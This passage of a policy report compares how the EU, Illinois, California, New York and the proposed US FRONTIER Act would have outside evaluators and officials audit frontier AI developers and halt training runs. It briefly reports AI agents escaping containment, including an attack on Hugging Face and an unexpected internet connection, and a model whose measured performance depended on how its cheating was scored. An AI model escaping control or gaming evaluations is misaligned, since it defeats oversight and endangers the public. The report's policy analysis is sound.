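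Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the possible consequences of a bad result, which include corrective measures and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the European market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act.

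So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered safety, security and the use of independent external evaluators, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about this year's escapes, including how many had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

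Formal proceedings may begin this month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". By that account, the Commission has not yet used its evaluation powers over these incidents or kept either company's models off the market.

Limited capacity is one possible reason for the slow start. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, and American export control orders delayed its testing of Anthropic's Mythos by months, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

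The other reason is a legal dispute that matters for training runs. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say that current rules don't cover research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. One of its officials told Punto Informatico, more narrowly, that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they start to apply if the model escapes and affects the market, as happened with Hugging Face.

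The Act's wording gives the parliamentarians a good case. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission's position is stronger when the escaped model is a version of one already on sale, because the provider then has a continuing duty to manage that model's risks. If a company trains a model and keeps it to itself, the European rules may begin to apply only after something has gone wrong.

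### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version that preceded the final bill, has a fairly detailed audit section. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the same main elements in its summary of the final bill.

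A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but organisations like AVERI are still writing them for frontier AI.

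These independence rules are looser than those for financial auditors. The ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but probably not from selling it monitoring software. However, the report must disclose conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages them.

The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. For security, the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid copying or note-taking. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

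The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. But the clause on official access refers only to the report "with redactions". If a developer redacted an important finding, the state might have to go to court to read it.

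The act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report to the auditor. This omission is significant because OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked with outside investigators. The legislature could fix it by adding a few words.

A bad audit has no automatic consequence. The Illinois attorney general can sue a developer that failed to follow its own safety framework, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Larch, the invented company with $9 billion in revenue over three years (about $3 billion a year), could be fined about $90 million in the EU, 90 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation. The embarrassment of a published report would probably matter more to Larch than the Illinois fine.

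The audit is also annual, while 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so several runs could start and finish between audits. The act partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the emergency management agency summaries of the risks from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

### California

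California came close to requiring audits earlier with SB 1047, which would have made developers of covered models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Developers would have published a redacted audit report and shown the attorney general the unredacted version on request. This arrangement is clearer than the one in Illinois.

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms. An auditor checking compliance would have had to consider the harder question of whether the precautions were reasonable, as well as whether the company had taken the ones it promised. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, his main stated objections were to its focus on large models and its neglect of how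 people use them, not to the audits.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has no audit requirement, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by truthfully reporting that.

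Two laws that Newsom signed this autumn deal with the evaluators instead. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, with requirements on their expertise and methods. It takes effect on 1 January under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

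Neither law fills the gap in SB 53. A 2025 California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires. If the final text has the same definition, the registry's rules won't apply to any frontier audits until California requires them.

California started with standards for assessors, while Illinois started by requiring developers to hire one. A developer that needs an Illinois audit in 2028 could choose an organisation that meets California's standards, which would give some assurance of quality that Illinois law doesn't require.

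Newsom also assembled an expert group to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers, and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the group was due to answer in November, but it is unclear whether it met that deadline. A recommendation in favour would not bind anyone. The legislature would have to pass another law to make an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic a legal duty, because SB 813 is voluntary.

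### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January and resembles SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but not to let an outsider check that they do. Bill A11636, introduced in the New York State Assembly on 29 July 2026 and sent to the science and technology committee, would also require an annual report by a "third party verifier".

The verifier would assess whether the developer had followed its framework. It would also identify parts of the framework that are too vague to check, judge whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and report whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. The last duty would have been useful this year, when METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company might have passed its threshold for faster research. A verifier in New York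 would have to include any such inconsistency in its report, but the state would see the full report only if it asked.

Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier that had no financial stake in them. After that, they would have to choose one that the state had accredited. The office that administers the RAISE Act would set the conditions by July 2028, including the minimum access a developer must give. It could also bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time. Accreditation would exclude incompetent verifiers, but a developer could still look for a lenient one among those accredited.

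The bill's reporting rules are stronger than the Illinois act's. The verifier, not the developer, would publish a summary within 60 days, and the office and the attorney general could inspect the full report on request. A developer that failed to hire a verifier or follow its framework would face the same penalties as in Illinois.

### Keeping the rules and having good ones

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from developers' own reports to independent verification. This fairly describes who does the checking in Illinois, but the auditor still checks the developer largely against promises the developer wrote.

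Illinois requires a company's published framework to describe its approach to a list of subjects, including internal use and recognised standards, but sets no maximum level of risk. OpenAI, for example, has a rule that a model needs safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. If OpenAI put that rule in its Illinois framework and then developed a "High" model without those safeguards, the auditor would have to report that OpenAI had followed the rule, even if the auditor thought it reckless.

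Because breaking one's own framework is a violation, companies have a perverse incentive to make vague or weak commitments. A promise to test a model "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test it every month. The New York bill has verifiers point out vague rules, but it does not address rules that are clear and too weak. In Illinois, a developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which at least lets critics object.

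Still, checking whether companies keep their promises is worthwhile, because evaluators can already do it reliably and a company that skips tests it promised to run has told the public something false about its precautions.

Judging whether the rules are good enough is harder, and these laws mostly leave it to officials. The European Commission can find that a developer has failed to reduce a systemic risk even if the developer followed its own framework perfectly. SB 1047 would have involved private auditors in that judgement through its reasonable-care standard, but no law in force does. Under the European Code, outside evaluators test the model itself, which an Illinois auditor need not do, but the developer decides whether the results are acceptable.

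None of these laws lets a private evaluator stop, delay or refuse a training run. In Illinois, an auditor can sign a highly critical report, and the attorney general can then seek a fine. In Europe, an evaluator can report a dangerous result, and the Commission may be able to keep the finished model off the market.

| Law | Who must be assessed | By whom | Against what standard | Who receives the report | What follows from a bad one |
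|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with two exceptions | Evaluators the developer appoints | Tests of the model, weighed against the developer's own criteria | AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary | The developer must reduce the risk before going ahead, if it finds the risk unacceptable |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers the AI Office decides to examine | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | The Act's duties and systemic risk | Commission | Corrective measures, fines or restrictions on sale |
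| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Auditor the developer hires | The act's requirements and the developer's own framework | State and public, with redactions | Attorney general may seek up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of covered models | Auditor the developer hires | The bill's duties, including reasonable care | Public, with redactions; attorney general in full on request | Attorney general could have sued |
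| California, SB 53 | Nobody | None required | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No frontier developer, unless another law requires an audit | Verification organisations and registered auditors | Depends on the assessment | Depends on the assessment | No power over training |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | None required | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| New York, A11636 (bill) | Large frontier developers | Verifier the developer hires, accredited from 2029 | The developer's own framework, redactions and public statements | Public summary; state in full on request | Attorney general may seek up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

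## The FRONTIER Act and its licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would have private organisations with a federal licence judge whether an AI company's safety rules are strong enough. Illinois law won't require anyone outside the company to make that judgement, though from 2028 an auditor will check whether the company kept its own rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with two more members from each party. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face that week, and one sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the breakout as a reason for the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

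### Private regulators with a public licence

The idea goes back to at least 2019, when Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". A government would decide what outcome it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for clients and so have a reason to find better and cheaper methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fell short of the required outcome.

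Fathom has taken a version of this idea to legislatures around the country. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Fathom (2026) praised it for leaving test methods out of the statute, so that competing verifiers could improve them as the science advanced. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

Judging verifiers by outcomes works best where outcomes are frequent. A government that licensed private regulators for self-driving cars could count crashes per million miles and soon see which regulator's clients had the worst record. Catastrophes are too rare for this method. If five companies each had a 1% chance a year of causing one, the first would take about 20 years on average to occur, and it would provide evidence about only one verifier. In the meantime, officials would have to judge verifiers by near misses and by rechecking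 their work.

### Larch's first years under the Act

Larch, the fictional chatbot company in the top tier, would be subject to every duty in the bill. If, for example, the bill became law unchanged on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have until 28 August to issue rules on safety frameworks and verifiers' licences.

By 1 March 2028 Larch would have to publish its framework, explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects its parameters from theft and responds to incidents. By the same date it would need an auditor to check every year whether it was following the framework. The auditor would not need a licence. Most of the rules resemble those in Illinois.

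The duty to hire a licensed verifier starts later. Larch would have a year from the day the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier able to take on a client. If that happened on 1 March 2028, Larch could wait until 1 March 2029, and the first report might not arrive until that September, two and a half years after the bill became law. By then, the models covered could be very different from the ones Congress had in mind.

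The wording also starts the time limit for every company as soon as one verifier has room for a single client. If Larch hired that verifier, a rival might owe penalties for failing to hire one even though no other was available.

### The audit and the assessment

The auditor checks whether Larch kept its rules, while the verifier judges whether those rules, and the company's wider precautions against catastrophe, are good enough. Suppose Larch promises a hacking test before every release and runs each one on time, but its staff use new models with open internet access for months beforehand. The auditor would report full compliance, but the verifier should report a serious weakness, because the bill extends the assessment to internal use.

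| | Compliance audit (section 4) | Assessment (section 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Who does it | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | A licensed verifier |
| What they judge | Whether the developer complied with its framework | Whether the framework and the company's practices limit catastrophic risk enough |
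| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Security rules | The developer may forbid copying and note-taking | Restrictions must be reasonable and narrowly tailored |

On paper, the verifier would have better access than Apollo has at OpenAI. Larch would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, where the assessment reasonably required them. Under that rule, Larch would find it hard to justify limiting the verifier to a list of pre-approved employees. But the bill does not protect employees from being fired for speaking frankly to a verifier. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

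### What happens after a bad report

The verifier would send its report to Larch and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larch could not soften it first. Larch would then have 14 days to describe what it had done, or intended to do, about the recommendations. The verifier would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larch would have to send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the main findings.

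The verifier would have to file a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new information undermined an earlier finding. An unexpected internet connection, like the one at OpenAI in September, could require such a report. This requirement is close to the rule Brundage and colleagues wanted, under which an audit's conclusions lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

But Larch only has to answer the verifier's recommendations, not follow them. If it replied that it intended to do nothing, and the verifier called this inadequate, Larch would apparently have broken no rule in section 5. Promising a repair it didn't mean to make would be legally riskier, because the bill penalises material misrepresentations in Larch's report to the Under Secretary.

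The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap. However, the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing verifiers, and Larch's lawyers would argue that it gives no power over developers. The Under Secretary could instead tighten the minimum requirements for every company's framework, but that would require public rulemaking. Fathom's main request for the next version is that it give the government more tools to make companies fix weaknesses early.

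Larch would also publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days. It could redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its own safeguards, public safety, national security or privacy, but only as far as reasonably necessary, and it would have to explain the redactions. Anthropic could probably have justified many of its redactions to METR's November assessment on these grounds. Under the bill, though, the Under Secretary and the attorney general could demand the full report. A participating state attorney general could also ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that looked too broad. The bill doesn't entitle the verifier to request such a review or to publish its own account.

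The audit rules are less clear. One clause requires Larch to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, but another clause, about the audit report, mentions only a redacted copy.

Most violations would cost up to $1 million for each day they continued. A year-long violation could cost Larch $365 million, about 12% of its annual revenue. This serious penalty would apply to hiding records from a verifier, but not to ignoring the verifier's advice.

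The bill does not require approval before a training run. The verifier can look at training and decide to report more often than every six months, but it cannot delay a run.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The verifier would have to decide whether Larch had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill before the U.S. House defines this as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

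A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving help with a weapon that was not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

For a single type of catastrophe, the simplest reading of the standard is that a model passes if

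B > p × L

where B is the value of the anticipated benefits, p is the probability of the catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose Larch expects a model to bring $20 billion of benefits in a year, and the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. American transport officials have valued preventing a death at about $13 million when assessing safety rules, which would make L $130 billion. The model would pass if p was below 20/130, or about 15%. Few people would accept a 15% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the limit falls to about 0.15%.

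Evaluators cannot estimate p nearly as precisely as this requires. A hacking test might measure how often a model breaks into a practice network, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

B is no easier to estimate. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or how far ahead to look. An expert in computer security has no special knowledge of how much a model will add to medical research, and would probably have to rely on forecasts from the company that wants to pass.

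There is a case for weighing benefits against risks, since medicines regulators do it and a rule that allowed no risk would ban every capable model. But clinical trials measure a drug's benefits and many of its risks. The people who bear those risks are also mostly patients who hope to benefit, whereas a catastrophe caused by Larch's model could kill people who never use it.

The comparison is also flawed because it weighs total benefits against total risk. Suppose the $20 billion model has an expected loss of $5 billion, and a $10 million safeguard would reduce this to $1 billion. The model would pass without the safeguard. A better rule would also require any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. As written, the bill allows more danger as a model becomes more useful, which is awkward because the same abilities often make a model both useful and dangerous.

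In practice, a verifier would probably avoid the sum. It could take the worst plausible case, accept the company's estimate of the benefits for the sake of argument, and work out how unlikely the catastrophe would have to be for the benefits to outweigh it. It could then judge whether the evidence supported such a low probability and whether Larch had left out an obvious precaution. The Under Secretary's rules could require this approach and set a maximum probability for the worst outcomes. Otherwise, two honest verifiers could reach opposite answers because one was more optimistic about the benefits.

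### How a verifier would win and lose its licence

An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would follow up its recommendations, how it would keep its methods current, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate to "ensure" that the models the applicant assessed met the standard.

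If an official read the second condition literally, no applicant could meet it, because a verifier can't ensure anything about a company that is free to ignore its advice. An official who wanted the regime to work would read it loosely, but one who didn't could refuse every applicant, and the developers' duty to hire a verifier would then never begin.

The bill leaves the detailed rules on independence to the Under Secretary. METR, which takes no money from developers, would have a stronger claim to independence than Apollo, which charges fees and has monitoring tools. But a licensed verifier would probably depend on fees from a few very large companies, because the bill has each developer hire its own verifier and creates no common fund. Specialists such as SecureBio could work as subcontractors under the same conflict-of-interest rules.

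The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan is materially misleading, its methods become obsolete, it loses its independence, it seriously departs from its plan, or it fails in its legal duties. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models it verified fail to meet the standard, unless the verifier shows that it reported the relevant weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the models failed because the developer did not act.

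Whether this would keep verifiers honest depends on how often officials check their work, as with the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Suppose a licence is worth $100 million, and a harsh report carries a 20% chance of losing a client worth $50 million, an expected loss of $10 million. Leniency is then more profitable unless it carries more than a 10% chance of losing the licence. If only a catastrophe would expose it, that chance might be 1%, and the verifier would have a financial reason to be lenient.

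The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments at any time to reproduce earlier findings, which could raise the odds of catching a bad report. In this example, officials would have to recheck at least one report in ten and reliably catch the bad ones. The bill doesn't clearly fund these checks. Developers would pay fees to cover the public register, but not the supervision of verifiers.

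The escape rule gives a verifier a reason to list every weakness it can think of, because it can keep its licence if it mentioned the one that later mattered. It could still please its client by concluding that the precautions were acceptable overall. The Under Secretary might then receive long lists of recommendations with little indication of which were urgent. Requiring verifiers to rank weaknesses and identify any that justified a failing verdict would help.

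Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed verifiers to be careful, because the bill gives them immunity from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, even if they were careless. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. One reason for the immunity is that a nonprofit of METR's size could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might be unable to insure against one. But the immunity leaves loss of the licence as almost the only penalty for a careless verifier, and with few verifiers available, an official might hesitate to revoke it.

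### Emergency orders

A verifier could not stop anything itself. If it found that a model fell short of the standard in a way that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could issue an emergency order with or without a referral.

With these orders, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, in whole or in part. An order might stop a reinforcement learning run, for example, or allow staff to use the model only without internet access. The power covers every frontier developer, including Rowan, the invented company with huge spending and almost no revenue, but Rowan would have no licensed verifier to warn of a danger.

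It is less clear whether an order could stop a company's first large pre-training run. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a model that has used only half that much doesn't yet qualify. A judge might still allow the order, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that large. The company could reply that there was no frontier model to suspend. Congress could prevent this dispute by expressly covering models still in training.

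The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. The Secretary would need only a preliminary determination to issue it, but would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. Larch could request a hearing within 10 days and would be entitled to a decision within 30 more days. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof.

A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time, but would have to lift it once the danger had passed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the suspended model and later models that the company trained largely on its outputs.

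Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the government issued a final one. The government could therefore halt a training run for up to 45 days without defending its evidence in court. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could then set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

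The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* warns that a government with wide power to shut down models could use it against companies whose models produce content it dislikes. Cato was discussing AI safety bills in general, and wants officials to have to defend any shutdown before a judge. The FRONTIER Act only partly provides for that, but it makes section 8 the only route by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

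The Secretary might also do too little. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and has to consult that official about an order, but can ignore the advice. The bill sets no deadline for answering a verifier's referral. Congress would receive a copy of any order within three days, but might never hear of a referral that did not lead to an order.

The legal test is also demanding. To halt OpenAI's work after the July attack, the Secretary would have needed to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The September escape, in which an agent queried a public chatbot, would have been an even weaker case for a halt. OpenAI might have had to report both incidents within 72 hours, but the government probably could not have ordered it to pause.

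### State laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not spare existing laws. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

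The clause has no delayed start date. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the three states might have to stop enforcing their frontier laws at once, while Larch would not need a federal framework until a year later. During that year, Larch might have no legal duty in the United States to publish a framework. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

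Some companies would escape more permanently, such as the retailer described earlier, which has high revenue but spends relatively little on AI. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, California would require it to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the retailer's AI spending is too low for the large tier, and California could no longer impose the requirement itself.

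States would keep a role in enforcing the federal rules. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors' June draft would have overridden state rules for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill overrides fewer kinds of state law, but it has no expiry date.

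### What supporters and critics want

The narrower clause won over some sceptics. Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, had worried about the June draft, but in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases she called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far. She still wanted improvements. AVERI wants compulsory audits, so its support for the audit provisions is no surprise.

In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the bill's proposal for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment, though OpenAI supported only parts of the bill. OpenAI had published its own plan for federal rules in June, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined provision by provision. The company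 also has a commercial reason to prefer one national standard, because it faces several state laws.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" when he co-sponsored it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that by late August he was seeking new language on containing AI systems. This would address a weakness in the bill, which regulates in some detail how companies assess and report risks but sets no specific rule for isolating a dangerous test.

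Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat with his own bill for government reviews, doubts that private testers can take the government's place. He argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The FRONTIER Act's annual report on the market for verifiers would show Congress whether they had enough capacity, but the bill doesn't give verifiers access to classified information about weapons.

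### After the November elections

The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other or overlapping AI measures cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

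This Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act under a new number, and it would have to restart the committee process.

Democrats won both chambers in November, which should help Trahan more than Obernolte. On 19 November she released an outline of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet published the text. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and losing his support would hurt the bill if he could bring other Republicans with him.

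Democrats' new majorities are too small to pass a law without Republican help. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

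## Who could stop a training run, and on what grounds

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could halt a training run, and only in an emergency. Other proposals would have the government act earlier, or would involve a court, an intelligence agency or a network of national institutes. The proposals also differ on who has to prove what, which often decides the outcome when the evidence is unclear.

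### From a published report to a refused permit

A bad finding by an evaluator could have any of these consequences, from the mildest to the most forceful.

| Consequence | Who decides | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The evaluator, if its contract or the law allows it | Nobody, unless the developer sues for defamation and has to show that the report is false |
| Report to a regulator | The evaluator | Nobody; a reasoned concern is enough |
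| Required correction | An agency | The agency must show that the developer falls short of a rule |
| Fine | A court or an agency | The government must show that the developer broke the law |
| Temporary hold | A senior official | The official needs some evidence of serious danger, and must make a fuller case soon afterwards |
| Stop order | A court, or an agency whose decision a court can review | The government must show that continuing is too dangerous |
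| Refusal of a permit | An agency | The developer must show that the run is safe enough |

An evaluator should not have to prove a danger before reporting it. A report doesn't restrict the developer, and a regulator that heard only about proven dangers would hear about them too late.

An American agency that wants to fine a developer may have to make its case in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seeks a financial penalty for fraud, the accused has a right to a jury trial. The Court has let agencies impose some other penalties themselves, such as those for unsafe workplaces, and it is unclear which rule would apply to AI safety.

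A refused permit comes last because a run that needs a permit can't begin if officials do nothing, whereas an ordinary run goes ahead until someone orders it to stop.

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the burden of proof matters. METR's estimates ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored cheating. Under a 40-hour limit, the side with the burden of proof would probably have lost, whether that was the government trying to prove that the model exceeded the limit or OpenAI trying to prove that it was below it.

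### A permit before training

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a bill the advocacy group drafted for Congress, would require developers to get a permit before training the systems of most concern. The government could therefore prevent a run without having to show that anything had gone wrong. The bill also includes hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, emergency powers and a dedicated government office.

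In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how a country might gradually come to require government approval for training runs. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment with evidence about the expected capabilities, the security of the run and the plans for testing. Outside auditors might review this assessment. Eventually developers would need the regulator's approval for the run. Belfield compares this to the approval that governments require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

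American regulators limit expected public casualties to 0.0001 per rocket launch. They can estimate casualties from the rocket's failure rate, where the debris would fall and how many people live there. The US nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a pre-training run, so a regulator would have to judge the precautions instead.

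Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out both sides. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. He points out that a model may answer biology questions well without being able to give such help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make the developer provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, they would have the developer explain how its system reaches conclusions, but they accept that this is not possible today.

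A law could divide the burden of proof between the developer and the government. The developer should have to show that its parameters are secure, its training environment is sealed and its monitoring works, because it controls all three and can provide the evidence. If it does so and the government still wants to stop the run, the government should have to explain why those precautions are not enough. This would block a careless run without requiring anyone to prove that an unfinished model is harmless.

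### A halt that a court must approve

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, would let the government act first but require it to go to court within days. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published this year, proposes giving a few senior officials the power to halt a model's development, internal use or release. They could also order particular precautions or recall a model already in use.

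An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case on an expedited timetable, but it would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. ARI does not specify how long that period would be. The losing side could appeal.

The plan would cover any company that has started a run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would almost certainly cover Rowan, the fictional laboratory that spends billions and sells almost nothing.

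To uphold an order, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, that phrase usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, so a judge could find substantial evidence and still think the official was probably wrong.

The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle. A half-trained model on a secure server might harm nobody for months, until the company gives it tools or a thief copies it. An official who waited until the harm was imminent could miss the best time to stop the run.

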